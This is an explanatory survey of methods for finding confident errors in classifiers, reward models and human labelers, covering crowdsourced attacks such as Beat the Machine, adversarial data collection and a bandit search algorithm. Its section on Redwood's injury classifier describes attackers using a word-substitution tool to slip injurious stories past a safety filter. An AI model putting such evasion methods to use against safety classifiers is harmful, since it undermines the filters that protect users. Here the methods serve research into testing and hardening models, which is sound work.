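# Searching for confident blind spots in reward models and human labelers

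## What it means to be confidently wrong

A confident error is a wrong judgment that a machine-learning model or a person makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, is trained to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Every dog in its training data is black, and every cat is white or brown. The animals also differ in nose shape, whiskers and eyes, but the classifier can fit its training data using color alone. When it is given a picture of a white dog, it labels the dog a cat with a high confidence score, because the dog's color closely matches that of the cats in the training data.

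Lakkaraju and colleagues counted an error as confident when the score for the wrong label was above 0.65. That is a low threshold for a two-way choice, where 0.5 is a coin flip, but the literature has no agreed threshold. Early papers call such an error an "unknown unknown". Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost introduced the name in *Beat the Machine* in 2011, borrowing it from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary.

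White dogs are a blind spot of this classifier. A blind spot is a describable group of cases where confident errors cluster. The description makes it more useful than a list of mistakes, because anyone who has it can predict the next failure and collect the missing photographs. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by biased training data cluster in this way and that the available features can describe the clusters. If either assumption fails, a search can do no better than random sampling, because finding one mistake doesn't help locate the next.

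Someone also has to look at the picture and see a dog. A search gets this label from an oracle, a source, usually a human, whose labels it treats as correct. Each question takes time or money, so the search has a query budget, a limit on the number of cases it can send to the oracle. In the formal set-up of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the oracle takes a case and returns its "true label". Calling the label true is harmless for cats and dogs, but in general an oracle is only a person whose answer the search does not question.

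Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, draw the space of possible inputs as a map, with a line where the classifier's answer changes from one category to the other. Low-confidence errors lie along that line, while confident errors form isolated regions well away from it.

Random label noise affects all kinds of cases equally. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models it by flipping each label with the same fixed probability, and cites concerns that noise affects more than 25 percent of HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of human preferences. Repeated labeling reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a misconception that all the labelers share. If each of five labelers independently errs a quarter of the time, their majority errs about a tenth of the time.

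Adversarial perturbations are different again. They are small, targeted changes to an image's pixels, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel the image with high confidence. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) distinguish these manipulated images from ordinary ones that people read reliably and models get confidently wrong. The picture of the white dog is an ordinary image in this sense.

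### Calibration and active learning

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so even a well-calibrated judge will make some confident errors. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) point out in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* that 30 percent of the predictions made with 70 percent confidence should be wrong. Finding errors at that rate reveals nothing new about the model. A blind spot has more errors than the stated confidence implies.

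Neural networks are not always well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared LeNet, an early image classifier, with ResNet, a later and more accurate one. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while ResNet's was substantially higher than its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of models do better, but that both accuracy and calibration still fall when the cases differ from the training data, as white dogs do.

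Even perfect calibration would not rule out blind spots, because calibration is an average. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains this with weather forecasts. A forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain on two kinds of day, perhaps in different seasons. It rains on 20 percent of the first kind and 40 percent of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, it rains on 30 percent of days overall, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Similarly, suppose the cat classifier labels 1,000 photographs "cat" with 90 percent confidence, and 100 of them show dogs, just as its confidence implies. If 80 of those dogs are white, the classifier is wrong about every white dog in the batch but only about 2 percent of the other photographs. Bennette and colleagues corrected the confidence scores of all their classifiers before searching, and still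 found errors at a higher rate than the corrected scores implied.

Developers usually choose what to check by active learning. They train a model on some labeled cases, run it on many unlabeled ones, send the least confident predictions to the oracle, add the answers to the training data and repeat. A person checks a photo when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat, but nobody checks the photos the model is certain about. This is a sensible way to spend a labeling budget. *CAMEL* (2026), a method for training models that judge pairs of answers, found that most errors came from low-confidence decisions and that accuracy rose sharply with confidence.

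Uncertainty sampling, however, is close to the worst available procedure for finding confident errors. Attenberg and colleagues complained that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". A white dog with a high cat score would be among the last images chosen for labeling. *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020) shows the effect on a small artificial problem, where uncertainty sampling finds one boundary between the categories and keeps refining it. It samples from a region with no labeled data, where the classifier's certainty has no basis, only after the oracle has labeled every other candidate.

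Rescaling the confidence scores does not change this, because the order of the queue stays the same. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports an experiment in which rescaling the uncertainties barely changed how well active learning performed at predicting the formation energy of materials.

Random checks avoid the bias, but they are inefficient when errors are rare. Attenberg and colleagues describe a company that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up less than 0.1 percent of the web. If its classifier is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had labeled harmless. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to guide the search, such as paying people to think of cases a model might get wrong, or using a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited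 number of trials among options whose value is unknown at the start.

### Reward models

The same trouble arises in the models that grade the output of chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then use the reward model's scores to train the language model further. In current practice this is one stage among several. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers increasingly train on the result of that check. Preference training covers style and subtler qualities that people want but cannot easily quantify, so reward models tend to be used where no answer key exists.

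The raw material is a preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a mark by a labeler, the person whose judgments serve as training data, to show which response is better. Pairs are easier to judge than single responses. A labeler may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, and still be sure which of two is more accurate. The reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that a labeler would prefer response 1 to response 2:

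P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses' scores differ by 0.2, the reward model gives the higher-scored one a 0.55 probability of being preferred. If they differ by 4, the probability is 0.98. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a high score alone doesn't indicate certainty. A large gap does indicate confidence, so a reward model is confidently wrong when it scores the worse response much higher than the better one. *WildReward* (2026) uses this gap as a proxy for confidence and concludes that it can filter out uncertain predictions. Another method, one of several compared in *RewardUQ* (2026), is to train an ensemble of models for the same task and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. But models trained on the same data may share a blind spot and agree on the wrong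 answer.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. A pair ranked correctly with a gap of 4 adds about 0.02 to this sum, while the same gap in the wrong direction adds about 4.02. Training therefore penalizes confident errors heavily, but only on pairs in the dataset. Many different ways of scoring other pairs fit the labels equally well, so the data do not determine which one the model learns.

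Reward models, like image classifiers, can be confidently wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, and ran it on RewardBench, a standard test made of pairs with a known better response. The model ranked 433 pairs wrongly. In those errors, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.8, which corresponds to 98 percent confidence, and some gaps reached 20. A second model, which also learned from labels of how much better one response was, made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5 and none above about 2.5. Some of that reduction may have occurred because the second training method keeps all scores smaller.

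Once trained, the reward model is used to train another model, the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) maximizes r − λD, where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and λ is a small constant that discourages it from moving too far. The study's preference models were less well calibrated at high scores, which is where this training pushes the policy. White dogs appear in a photo classifier's inputs only as often as people photograph them, whereas reinforcement learning makes the policy produce more of whatever the reward model overrates.

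### Whose error is it?

When a reward model prefers the worse of two responses, the cause can be the labels or the model itself. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the first label error, which comes from the limits of human judgment, and the second generalization error. If labelers favor an answer with an impressive but false claim because they don't notice that it is false, a reward model that scores such answers highly has accurately learned the labelers' mistake. If labelers rightly favor longer answers because the longer ones they saw were more complete, a reward model that goes on to reward padding has generalized incorrectly from correct labels.

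More labels of the same kind can fix the padding problem if they include padded answers, but they would only reinforce the false claim. Label errors of this sort are also hard to detect statistically, because they vary with the content of the case. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that algorithms designed for uniform noise are often poor at detecting errors that depend on features of what the labeler is judging.

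The model and the labeler can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. If both are wrong, they chose the same response, because there were only two to choose from.

| | Labeler right | Labeler wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Sound agreement: nothing to find | False alarm: the two disagree, and the search records a correct judgment as an error |
| **Model wrong** | Catchable error: the two disagree, and the search records a real error | Shared error: the two agree, and the search records nothing |

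A search that uses the labeler as its oracle can detect only whether the model and the labeler agree. Standard measurements have the same limit. *RewardUQ* classifies predictions as confident or unconfident and as true or false, but it counts a prediction as true if the model gave the higher score to the response marked as preferred in the dataset. Its confident false predictions therefore include both catchable errors and false alarms, while shared errors are counted as true predictions. Where shared errors cluster, the model and its oracle have a shared blind spot.

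The early work explicitly set this difficulty aside. Attenberg and colleagues assumed "that the truth would not be in dispute if known", and Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested repeated labeling as a remedy for noisy crowdworkers. Both are reasonable when the question is whether a picture shows a dog, but less so for a long program or a scientific analysis, which AISI warns may take too much time or skill for a human supervisor to evaluate accurately. Every search for confident errors depends on someone who can tell that the judgment it turns up was wrong, and what such a search can find when nobody can tell is still an open question.

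## Paying people to find cases that defeat a model

### Beat the Machine

A reviewer would have to read 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that the classifier had missed. Those pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier had wrongly flagged. Attenberg and colleagues mainly wanted to find the missed pages, so their system, Beat the Machine, pays members of the public to search for them.

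Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, recounts that his group first tried a simpler approach, paying workers just to find example pages of a given type. After a while the new pages resembled the old ones. The resulting classifier did very well in tests on pages from the same collection but was confidently wrong about pages unlike any in it.

In the first version of Beat the Machine, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses, and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had misjudged. Separately recruited judges took anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours to decide what each page contained, and in the meantime workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The designers therefore showed workers the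 classifier's classification immediately and gave them provisional points, which became money when a judge confirmed the error.

Even with faster feedback, workers tended to submit harmless pages that the classifier had flagged instead of hate speech it had passed. Harmless pages are so common that these errors were much easier to find. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong about them. The designers then split the task in two, one for hateful pages that the classifier passed and one for harmless pages that it flagged. This made the instructions easier to follow and let the system reject useless submissions immediately. For example, it could reject a page submitted as missed hate speech if the classifier had clearly labeled that page as hate speech.

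The last change made the bonus rise with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, reaching 50 cents when that confidence was close to 100 percent. Under a flat bonus, an error made with low confidence had earned as much as one made with high confidence. Workers also earned a little for a page that the classifier judged correctly but with low confidence, such as 60 percent. The new rule gave workers a reason to look for confident errors, since borderline cases earned little.

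Attenberg and colleagues compared Beat the Machine with stratified sampling, a common form of quality control. They divided the range of confidence scores into equal bands and had people inspect the same number of random pages from each band. This finds more errors than plain random sampling because it checks a larger share of the pages that the classifier is unsure about. For hate speech, the classifier had mislabeled 9 percent of the inspected pages, compared with 27 percent of the pages that Beat the Machine workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16 percent and just over 25 percent.

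The percentages are not quite comparable, because workers could see the classifier's output before submitting a page and drop their failed attempts, and because the comparison leaves out the time they spent searching. The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100 percent confidence, whereas most errors from stratified sampling were close to the classifier's decision boundary.

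The errors that workers found might still have had nothing in common. To test this, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier only on these errors. It had to distinguish offensive pages that the original classifier had passed from harmless pages that it had flagged, and they tested it on errors held out of its training. If the errors were unrelated, learning about some would not help with the rest. The new classifier did well, which suggests that the errors fell into regions with their own patterns. A classifier trained on the errors from stratified sampling did worse, as one would expect with borderline cases. Each classifier was also of little use on the other's errors, so the two methods were finding different kinds of mistake.

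Some of this coherence may come from how people search. Ipeirotis reports that once workers found a hole, such as multilingual pornography, they kept probing it. A hundred pages from one hole are easy to learn from, even if the classifier's other errors have no pattern. To address this, he introduced another pay scale, with the highest reward for a confident error of a new kind, a medium one for a confident error in a known hole, and a low one when the classifier was already unsure.

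He also reports that the team could not add the errors to the existing classifier's training without making it worse overall, but they could predict where it was likely to be wrong. A longer journal version of the work appeared in 2015. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described applying the idea to misconduct in financial institutions. He asked independent financial analysts to look for kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught.

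### Adversarial data collection

Language researchers turned the game into a way of building datasets called adversarial data collection, in which a person tries to write examples that a live model gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. The worker receives a passage and a target label, and has to write a statement that fits the label but that the model labels differently. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew what the goose was called. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

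Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and kept trying until it failed or they ran out of tries. Two other people then checked the label, a third broke ties, and the writer earned a bonus only if the checkers confirmed the error. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new examples and had workers try to fool it. From the second round on, workers faced a group of models, with one picked at random for each turn, so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

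| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the writer counted as model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Attempts that verifiers confirmed as model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The third round was no harder for the workers than the second, possibly because it added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate fell again, to 6.9 percent. Over all three rounds, verifiers confirmed only about half of the errors that writers thought they had found.

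Training on the new examples made models harder to fool in the same way. RoBERTa, a language model of the time, scored 33 percent on the new test cases after training on existing data, no better than guessing among three labels. Adding the new examples raised this to 54 percent, while accuracy on two standard test sets hardly changed. On a separate set of stress tests, accuracy on numerical reasoning rose from 62 to 81 percent, but accuracy on negation and word overlap stayed about the same. Workers had often used numbers to try to fool the model. Of the first-round examples that an expert analyzed, 38 percent involved quantities, dates or ages.

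Unlike Beat the Machine, this procedure paid the same for any wrong label, regardless of the model's confidence. Some of the errors it finds are confident ones. *Dynabench* (2021) made the approach available on a public platform, which began with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech, according to *Dynaboard* (2021).

All four tasks use text, and people can write a new sentence in seconds, but a photograph that fools a classifier is much harder to produce. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) argue in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* that even searching the web for one is difficult enough to limit the method's scale. CATS4ML, a public challenge announced by Aroyo and Paritosh, avoided this problem by having people search Open Images, an existing collection of photographs. Participants paired an image with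 one of 24 labels and earned points if human raters disagreed with several models' average score for that pairing. The challenge drew 13,000 submissions, from which *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* derives a list of failure modes and a new test set.

Averaging over several models favors errors that many of them share, so the results depend less on any one model. The drawback of a fixed collection is that people can't find a white dog in it unless it already includes a photo of one.

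Han and colleagues also search an existing collection, but they ask people only to describe the images, not to guess what will fool the classifier. Their method then looks for confidently classified images that resemble one set of images by description and a different set by the classifier's internal features. One of their classifiers, trained only on zebras, birds and trains, labeled an airplane a bird with a confidence of 0.999. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines crowd workers with a bandit algorithm.

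### Training a classifier against its attackers

If people can find a model's confident errors, training on those errors might remove them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. A language model continued three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and a classifier was meant to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. They treated even one missed injury as a catastrophe, to represent failures that a real system must never make.

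The first attackers worked by hand. They could submit a story only if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier put the probability of one below 5 percent, so every story that did contain an injury was a confident error. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second stage, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier finds, and the team kept the paraphrases that were still classified as safe, using 12,514 of them for training. Researchers have also used software instead of human writers to run such attacks on reward models.

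For the third stage, which added 4,904 examples, the attackers had an editing tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

Labelers then judged all the examples and found an injury in 46 percent of the handwritten training examples, 21 percent of the paraphrases and 62 percent of the examples made with the tool. A paraphrase that gets past the classifier often no longer describes an injury, in which case the classifier has not made a mistake.

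Training on these examples roughly doubled the time needed to find a new failure. The average rose from 20 minutes for the original classifier to 44 for the final one when people searched by hand, and from 13 to 26 when they used the tool. The remaining failures were also less blatant, and more often implied an injury than described one. On ordinary stories, both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations, at cautious thresholds that also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones.

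A standard test would have shown no benefit from the training, because the original classifier already made almost no errors on ordinary cases. The training did increase the time needed to beat the classifier, but only with the kinds of attack it had trained on, and a person with the tool could still beat it in under half an hour.

### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers still filter for questions that models fail, now with far stronger models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, do this to collect questions that people find easy and leading models sometimes get wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A starting question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The writers then made four variants of each question, changing names, order or layout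 but keeping the logic, and kept to a similar rule: at least one model from a slightly larger panel had to get each variant wrong.

This produced 315 families of five questions. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families because fewer than three of four people solved the starting question. After an audit, they removed another 115, mainly for ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. They also removed one variant from each remaining family, leaving 544 questions in 136 families of four.

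Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The score fell to 86 percent on average when a model had to be right on four attempts at all four versions of a question. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the writers had finished, so most of these failures were made by models that nobody had attacked.

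The exam does not measure confidence directly, but repeated attempts give some indication of it. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. A developer could detect inconsistent answers by asking twice, so the questions that a model always fails are better candidates for confident errors. The models also expressed no doubt in most of their wrong answers. By one AI judge's count, OpenAI's models hedged in 7 percent of the cases they failed, Google's in 14 percent and Anthropic's in 39 percent. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether hedging is a useful warning sign.

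The failures are also hard to describe as blind spots. They do cluster broadly, since 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading an image, but within a family, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four versions. Yet different models tended to fail on the same version. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three versions together produced 11 failures. The description "spatial puzzle" doesn't capture what makes that version hard, and a developer who checked one model against another would often have found both failing.

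### Do the failures teach anything general?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using such data as a benchmark. The test contains only cases that the attacked model got wrong, so a new model that is "different without being better" can score higher because the test doesn't include the different mistakes it makes. Filtering also removes cases that require only skills the attacked model already has, so the test may not show when a later model has lost one of them.

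The results of *Adversarial NLI* support the first objection. RoBERTa outperformed BERT, an older model, on the standard tests. But on the cases that workers wrote against RoBERTa in the second and third rounds, the RoBERTa models under attack scored about 20 percent, while comparable BERT models scored about 33 percent, no better than guessing. Anyone who ranked the two by these cases would have preferred BERT, the weaker model. Nie and colleagues conclude that the models have different weaknesses.

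Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested how useful questions written to fool a model are as training data. They had 741 people write questions about short Wikipedia passages and randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote questions with no model present. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each success, so succeeding with all five questions doubled their pay.

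Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets. For RoBERTa, the gain over training on ordinary questions was 6 to 9 percentage points. On 12 existing question sets from other sources, models mostly did better after training on the ordinary questions. BERT did significantly better on nine of them, and by more than ten points on six. Training on adversarial questions often helped on DROP, but its makers had also built that set adversarially.

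One possible reason is that the questions that fooled BERT were less varied. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking about them. They asked more questions that required numerical reasoning, and some ignored the instructions and wrote puzzles about the numbers printed in the passage. Models also tended to learn more from a random selection of all the questions these workers wrote than from only those that fooled BERT, which fits this explanation.

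Kaushik and colleagues suggest one remedy, giving workers ordinary questions to edit, which would keep the range of topics closer to normal. They also found that the disadvantage shrank when they added the adversarial questions to existing training data, as Nie and colleagues had done. *Dynaboard* scores models on ordinary test sets as well as adversarial ones, so a model that merely makes different mistakes gains less. Bowman and Dahl do accept one adversarial use, a periodic competition that compares how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. The attack times for the injury classifier measure this kind of difficulty.

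These criticisms matter less to someone who wants to know where one particular model fails, because the search is meant to find failures specific to that model. *Humanity's First Exam* also shows that some of these failures carry over to later models. The harder problem is that a collection of failures doesn't show how often the model will fail in use. Workers who submit a thousand pages of multilingual pornography have shown that the blind spot exists, but the number reflects their persistence and pay, so it doesn't show how many such pages the classifier will process. Ipeirotis planned to measure how common each newly found error was on the web and to pay more for the common ones.

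### When the verifier is wrong

All of these schemes reward disagreement between a model and a verifier, and assume the verifier is right. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly assume that developers have some process that can recognize a catastrophe in any new example, and they chose injuries partly because people without special training can recognize them.

Verifier mistakes matter more in a dataset filtered for model failures than in an ordinary one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and that a model answers 90 percent of the other 950 correctly. It fails 95 of those, and it also appears to fail the 50 with wrong references, unless it happens to make the same mistake. The filter therefore keeps 145 questions, and about a third of them are faulty, compared with 5 percent of the candidates. The faulty share grows as the model improves. At 98 percent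 accuracy, the filter keeps 69 questions, and nearly three-quarters of them are faulty.

The audit of *Humanity's First Exam* is consistent with this. It removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, although some of those were removed for ambiguity or badly made variants. Afterwards, a second AI model rated only 3 percent of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible, so careful checking can fix much of the problem when the questions are elementary. Expert material is harder to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, cites a July 2025 audit that, according to its title, found about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

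Sometimes there is no clear right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but Bowman and Dahl note that some regulators have said yes. A worker who is paid a bonus for defeating the model can earn it with such a case even though the model made no clear mistake.

Even on easy questions, several verifiers can make the same mistake. People who tried the candidate questions for *Humanity's First Exam* were right 80 percent of the time, and a reviewer attributed nearly all of the wrong answers to the people rather than the questions. Three of the four people asked about an event that never happened named a real treaty. Kelly and colleagues could see the mistake because the question's writer had supplied a reference answer. If the majority answer had been the oracle, a model that named the same treaty would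 have passed, and the filter would have discarded the question as too easy.

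## Searching regions of data with a bandit algorithm

Lakkaraju and colleagues search with an algorithm and ask people only for labels, whereas Beat the Machine relies on people to search. The algorithm divides a pool of unlabeled cases into groups and sends a case from each group to the oracle. It then draws more of its remaining queries from the groups where errors have turned up.

The method treats the classifier as a black box. It uses the label and confidence score the classifier gives each case, and needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of how the classifier works. Lakkaraju and colleagues had in mind users of classifiers in medicine and criminal justice, who often have neither.

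### The payoff for each query

The user first chooses a critical class, the answer that does harm when it is wrong. In the experiment with photographs, it is "cat". The pool contains every test case that the classifier put in this class with confidence above 0.65. It can include a white dog labeled a cat, but not a cat labeled a dog. Finding the second kind of error requires another search, with "dog" as the critical class.

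Each query earns a payoff, or utility:

u(x) = h(x) − γ · cost(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the oracle contradicts the classifier about case x and 0 if it agrees. The cost of labeling the case is between 0 and 1, and γ is the weight on that cost. Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ to 0.2 and gave every photo a cost of 1, so an error is worth 0.8 and a correct prediction is worth −0.2. For text, the cost rises with length, from 0 for the shortest item to 1 for the longest.

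The goal is to choose cases one at a time so that the total payoff is as large as the budget allows. A tenth photo of the same white dog adds as much to the total as the first, which is one of later researchers' objections to this way of counting.

### Dividing the pool into groups

The grouping has to bring errors together before anyone knows where they are. It assumes that if two cases have similar features, and the classifier gave them the same label with similar confidence, the classifier probably processed them in the same way. If one is an error, the other is then likely to be one too.

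Every group has a short description, such as "contains the word *best* and does not contain the word *boring*". A standard algorithm generates a long list of candidate descriptions by finding frequent combinations of features. For photographs, the features are superpixels (small patches of similar pixels), and a description lists patches that a photo does or does not contain.

Each candidate description then gets a weight, and lower weights are better:

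weight = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

The term g₁ measures how far the features of the cases in the group lie from the group's center, and g₂ measures how far they lie from the centers of other groups. The terms g₃ and g₄ do the same for confidence scores. A good group is therefore compact and well separated in both features and confidence. The last term, g₅, counts the conditions in the description, which favors short descriptions. The λs weight the five terms.

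Finding the set of descriptions that covers the whole pool at the lowest total weight is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use a greedy method that, at each step, adds the description covering the most uncovered cases per unit of weight. A description that covers 30 new cases at a weight of 10 (3 per unit) is chosen over one that covers 50 at a weight of 25 (2 per unit). A case that fits several chosen descriptions goes to the group with the nearest center.

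For a pool of N cases, the total weight of the greedy solution is at most about ln N times the minimum, or about seven times the minimum for 1,000 cases. This guarantee requires that no weight be negative, which a formula with two subtracted terms does not ensure by itself. The guarantee also covers only how compact and well separated the groups are, so the errors may still be spread across many of them.

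### Choosing the next group

Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines can learn what each one pays only by playing it, but wastes a coin each time they play a poor one. In this search, each group corresponds to a machine, or "arm", and each query to a coin.

The algorithm first samples one case from every group. After that, it gives each group a score and draws a random case from the group with the highest one:

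score = average payoff + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is roughly the number of cases drawn from group i, and n is the total for all groups. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the search samples a group and slowly grows while the search samples elsewhere, so the search can return to a group that gave low rewards at first. Rules of this kind are called upper confidence bound (UCB) rules because the score is an optimistic estimate of the group's reward.

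Ordinary UCB assumes that each machine's average payoff stays the same, but here it changes because the search removes every case it has labeled. Suppose 12 of the 20 photos in a group show dogs, so the first draw has a 60 percent chance of finding one. If the first five draws find four dogs and a cat, 8 of the remaining 15 photos show dogs, or 53 percent. A run of cats would raise the share of dogs instead, but the algorithm keeps returning to the groups where it finds errors, and so uses up the errors in them.

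A common fix, discounted UCB, gives older results less weight at a fixed rate. But this also discounts results from groups that the search has not touched since, and someone has to choose the rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues replace the fixed rate with a weight that depends on how much of the group is left. For a group of N cases, the weight at time t of a result from time j is:

weight = (N − draws by time t) / (N − draws by time j)

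If the search has drawn one photo from a group of 20 by time j and five in total by time t, the weight is 15/19, or about 0.79. (The sentence that introduces this equation in the paper inverts the ratio, which would make old results count for more than new ones.) If the search has drawn nothing from the group between j and t, the weight stays at 1. The average payoff in the score uses these weights, and nᵢ is their sum.

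In a small made-up example of the rule, the classifier has confidently labeled photos in three groups as cats: 20 in group A, 50 in group B and 30 in group C.

| Query | Group sampled | Photo shows | A's score afterwards | B's score afterwards | C's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A, B, C | dog, cat, cat | 2.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 4 | A | dog | 1.99 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 5 | A | cat | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
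| 6 | C | dog | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| 7 | B | cat | 1.61 | 1.19 | 1.70 |

The search returns to A after its early success there and draws a cat, which lowers A's average enough for the uncertainty bonuses of B and C to overtake it. B and C are tied, and the search happens to try C, where it finds a dog it would have missed by staying with A. The second draw from B again finds no dog, so the eighth query goes back to C.

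### Results on four datasets

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with a known reason for the classifier to fail.

| Dataset | Critical class | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 movie review snippets | Positive | Removal of random subgroups of negative snippets from the training data |
| 10,000 subjective and objective snippets about movies | Objective | Removal of subgroups in the same way |
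| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Training on electronics reviews, testing on book reviews |
| 25,000 photos of cats and dogs | Cat | Training only on black dogs and on cats of other colors |

The budget was 20 percent of the pool, so random sampling would find 20 percent of the errors on average. The main results are for decision trees, which classify data by applying a series of simple tests.

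To check the grouping, they used entropy to measure how evenly the errors were spread over the groups. The entropy was 32 to 37 percent lower than for random groups of the same sizes, roughly the drop from errors spread evenly over eight groups (3 bits) to errors spread evenly over four (2 bits). The errors were therefore more concentrated than chance would make them, but far from all in one group. The entropy was also lower than for groups made by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, whether k-means used the features, the confidence scores or both.

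Next, they ran several bandit algorithms on the same groups and measured regret, the payoff each lost compared with always choosing the best group. Their version had the lowest regret on three datasets. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB did slightly better with a discount rate of 0.5, though its performance depended heavily on the rate. Ordinary UCB, which doesn't account for the shrinking payoffs, did worse than both on the photos.

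The complete method also had lower regret than simpler ways of choosing cases, including random sampling, querying the least confident predictions in the pool, and querying the cases least similar to the training data. The similarity methods had higher regret even though they used the training data, which was not available to the bandit.

The photo experiment shows how the algorithm searched three groups, which turned out to contain white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The algorithm sampled the white cats least, because the classifier had trained on white cats and was usually right about them. It sampled the chihuahuas often at first, until none were left, and it continued to sample the brown dogs.

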